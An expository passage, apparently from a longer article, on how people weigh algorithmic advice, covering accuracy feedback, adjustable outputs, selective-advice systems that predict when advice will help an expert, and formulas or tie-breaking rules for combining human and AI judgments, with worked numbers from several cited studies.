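Accuracy feedback can change what judges believe about the algorithm and about themselves. Jones and colleagues' participants followed helpful chatbots more than unhelpful ones only when they learned the correct answers. This feedback helped them choose between advisors, but it doesn't necessarily help people spot a good advisor's occasional mistake. Feedback about judges' own accuracy can backfire, as it seemed to do for people in He and colleagues' experiment who had underestimated their scores.

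Telling people how accurate an algorithm is may barely change the weight they give it. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer's prediction and were told that the computer was 68 percent accurate. They adjusted their predictions in only a minority of cases. Someone who is right 60 percent of the time should follow a program this accurate, if its errors are independent of hers, whenever they disagree, unless she knows something that sets the case apart.

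The format of the feedback matters too. In an experiment by You et al. (cited in He et al.), people showed less algorithm appreciation after seeing a series of performance figures than after seeing one average. You et al. attribute this to the extra mental effort a series requires. A series may also make individual failures more noticeable, and Dietvorst et al. (2015) found that seeing an algorithm err puts people off using it.

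In 2018 Dietvorst and colleagues found that letting people modify the algorithm's output could overcome that aversion. This changes the final step, because the judge now starts from the algorithm's estimate and decides how far to move from it. Suppose the buyer's typical error is 10, the algorithm's is 5, and the errors are independent. If she can only accept or reject its valuation, and she rejects it, her error is 10. If she can adjust it and moves a tenth of the way toward her own estimate, her error is 4.6, slightly better than the algorithm's. If she moves halfway, her error is 5.6, which is still much better than if she had rejected the valuation.

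Letting people adjust an algorithm's recommendations makes them more likely to follow it, but doesn't show them which recommendations need adjusting. According to Lee and colleagues, a later test by Sele and Chugunova (2024) found that people overseeing an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. The title of Sele and Chugunova's paper describes the overall result as increased uptake but decreased accuracy. An organisation may be justified in letting staff make adjustments if they won't otherwise use the software, but it shouldn't count on them to catch the errors.

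### Advice only when it should help

Another approach is to control which advice the judge sees. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) proposes a system that gives advice only when it predicts that the advice will help the particular expert.

The method begins with a trial period on cases where mistakes do no harm. The expert makes a decision and rates her confidence. An ordinary model then gives its advice and confidence level, and she accepts or rejects the advice. The system uses these records to learn to estimate p, the probability that she will accept advice that contradicts her decision, given the two levels of confidence. A separate model uses the facts of each case to estimate q, the probability that the advice is right.

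Contradicting an expert takes up her time even when she rejects the advice. If α is the cost of one disagreement, the expected loss from contradicting her is

expected loss = p × loss from the advice + (1 − p) × loss from her own decision + α

Suppose the decision is yes or no and every mistake costs 1. Her own decision is then wrong with probability q, and the advice is wrong with probability 1 − q. Without advice, the expected loss is q. Subtracting the expected loss with advice leaves p × (2q − 1) − α, so the system should contradict her only if

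p × (2q − 1) > α

With α at 0.1, ten disagreements cost as much as one mistake, and the rule works like this:

| Probability the advice is right | Probability she accepts it | p × (2q − 1) | Give the advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.06 | No |
| 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.09 | No |

In the second row the advice is good, but she will almost certainly reject it, so the system saves her the time. Experiments with people offer some support for the estimate of acceptance. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 disagreements between an AI and 27 participants, and found that people with more confidence in their first answer were less likely to adopt the AI's. The odds ratio was 0.58, which would reduce a 50 percent chance of acceptance to 37 percent.

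Wolczynski and colleagues also use the expected loss to decide what the system learns. Their advisor is a set of if-then rules, and training adds, removes and replaces rules to minimise the total loss. The resulting advisor can be less accurate than an ordinary model across all cases but more accurate where the particular expert it advises needs help. The confidence it displays is the share of past cases on which a rule was right.

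One study tested a selective advice system on simulated experts. One expert was right about heart disease in 90 percent of men and 60 percent of women, yet 97.5 percent confident about everyone. Women accounted for 65 percent of the cases in which the system contradicted this expert, though most patients were men. The expert was nearly twice as likely to accept the system's advice about women as the advice of an ordinary model that commented on every case. Once the burden of disagreements was included, the ordinary model left the expert worse off than no advice.

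In another simulation, the penalty for missing a case of heart disease was three times the penalty for a false alarm, and there was no penalty for disagreements. With these penalties, the same algebra favours suggesting the disease whenever its probability is above 25 percent. This explains why the selective system was right in only 35 percent of the cases where it contradicted the expert. In younger patients with the disease, it corrected 71 percent of the expert's missed diagnoses, compared with 49 percent for the ordinary model. The expert made 17.6 percent more mistakes with the selective system than alone, but most were false alarms.

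After finding that two out of three contradictions were wrong, a real cardiologist might stop listening, and the estimate of p would no longer hold. The simulated experts followed a fixed rule for accepting advice, so wrong advice didn't make them less receptive. They also treated the absence of advice as no information, whereas a person could reasonably take it as approval. The method can improve the mix of advice a judge receives, but not her ability to evaluate it.

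*Judge first, then ask* describes a 2026 study with human participants, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in which systems that learned when to show all, part or none of a recommendation did better than systems that always gave the same support.

### Letting a formula combine the answers

A mechanical rule takes the weighting away from the judge. She gives her estimate, the algorithm gives its own, and a formula combines them. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* uses the best possible combination of the two predictions as a benchmark for people who receive advice. For a judge with a typical error of 10 and independent errors, her own weighting, a simple average and the best fixed weight compare as follows:

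| Who or what sets the weight | Algorithm's error 5 | Algorithm's error 10 | Algorithm's error 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, at 0.3 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| Simple average | 5.6 | 7.1 | 11.2 |
| Best fixed weight | 4.5 | 7.1 | 8.9 |

Averaging the judge's estimate with the algorithm's works better than the usual discounting of the algorithm when the algorithm is at least as good as the judge, but it does harm when the algorithm is poor. An organisation with enough past cases can calculate the best fixed weight instead. With either method, the judge must answer before she sees the algorithm's estimate, because otherwise the formula counts that estimate twice. If she has already given it a weight of 0.4, averaging her answer with it raises its total weight to 0.7.

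Yes-or-no answers can't be averaged in this way. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a rule in which a person and an AI answer independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's advice breaks the tie. The researchers applied this rule to over 41,000 recorded decisions by 1,229 people, drawn from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, detecting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The rule was more accurate than people with AI advice in every dataset, by 4.45 percentage points overall (95 percent interval 3.73 to 5.27).

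The difference comes from disagreements. In a typical 100 cases, the AI disagreed with the person in 34. It was right in 21 of those and wrong in 13.

| | Person with AI advice finished right | Tie-breaker was right |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (21 cases) | 34%, or 7.1 cases | 71%, or 14.9 cases |
| AI wrong (13 cases) | 80%, or 10.4 cases | 47%, or 6.1 cases |
| Total | 17.5 cases | 21.0 cases |

Berger and colleagues blame both too little reliance on AI and a poor ability to tell when its advice is right. But the tie-breakers weren't much better at telling. They sided with the AI 71 percent of the time when it was right and 53 percent when it was wrong, a gap of 18 points, compared with 14 for people who received advice. Most of the gain came from siding with the AI more often. By these averages, a single person who adopted the AI's answer in every disagreement would also have got 21 answers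 right.

The tie-breaking rule was also more accurate than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all on fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51.1 percent of the time and made poor tie-breakers. On other tasks, any gain in accuracy has to be weighed against the extra labour, since the rule needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases. Berger and colleagues compared the rule with one advised person, not two. In live use, a tie-breaker would also know that the case was disputed, which could change how she answers.

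A judge who no longer decides can't act on what the formula leaves out. In the earlier short-lease example, averaging would double the buyer's error even if she knew the algorithm had missed the lease. Such knowledge can affect real decisions. Lee and colleagues cite a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which child welfare hotline workers were less likely to follow a risk score when the system displayed it incorrectly, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

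Averaging also makes responsibility less clear, because the result can differ from both the judge's estimate and the algorithm's. The judge may object to answering for a number she never chose. The tie-breaking rule avoids this because at least one person has independently chosen every final answer. An organisation could instead let the judge veto the formula. She could then use what she knows about the lease, but she would have to work out which of the formula's answers are wrong.
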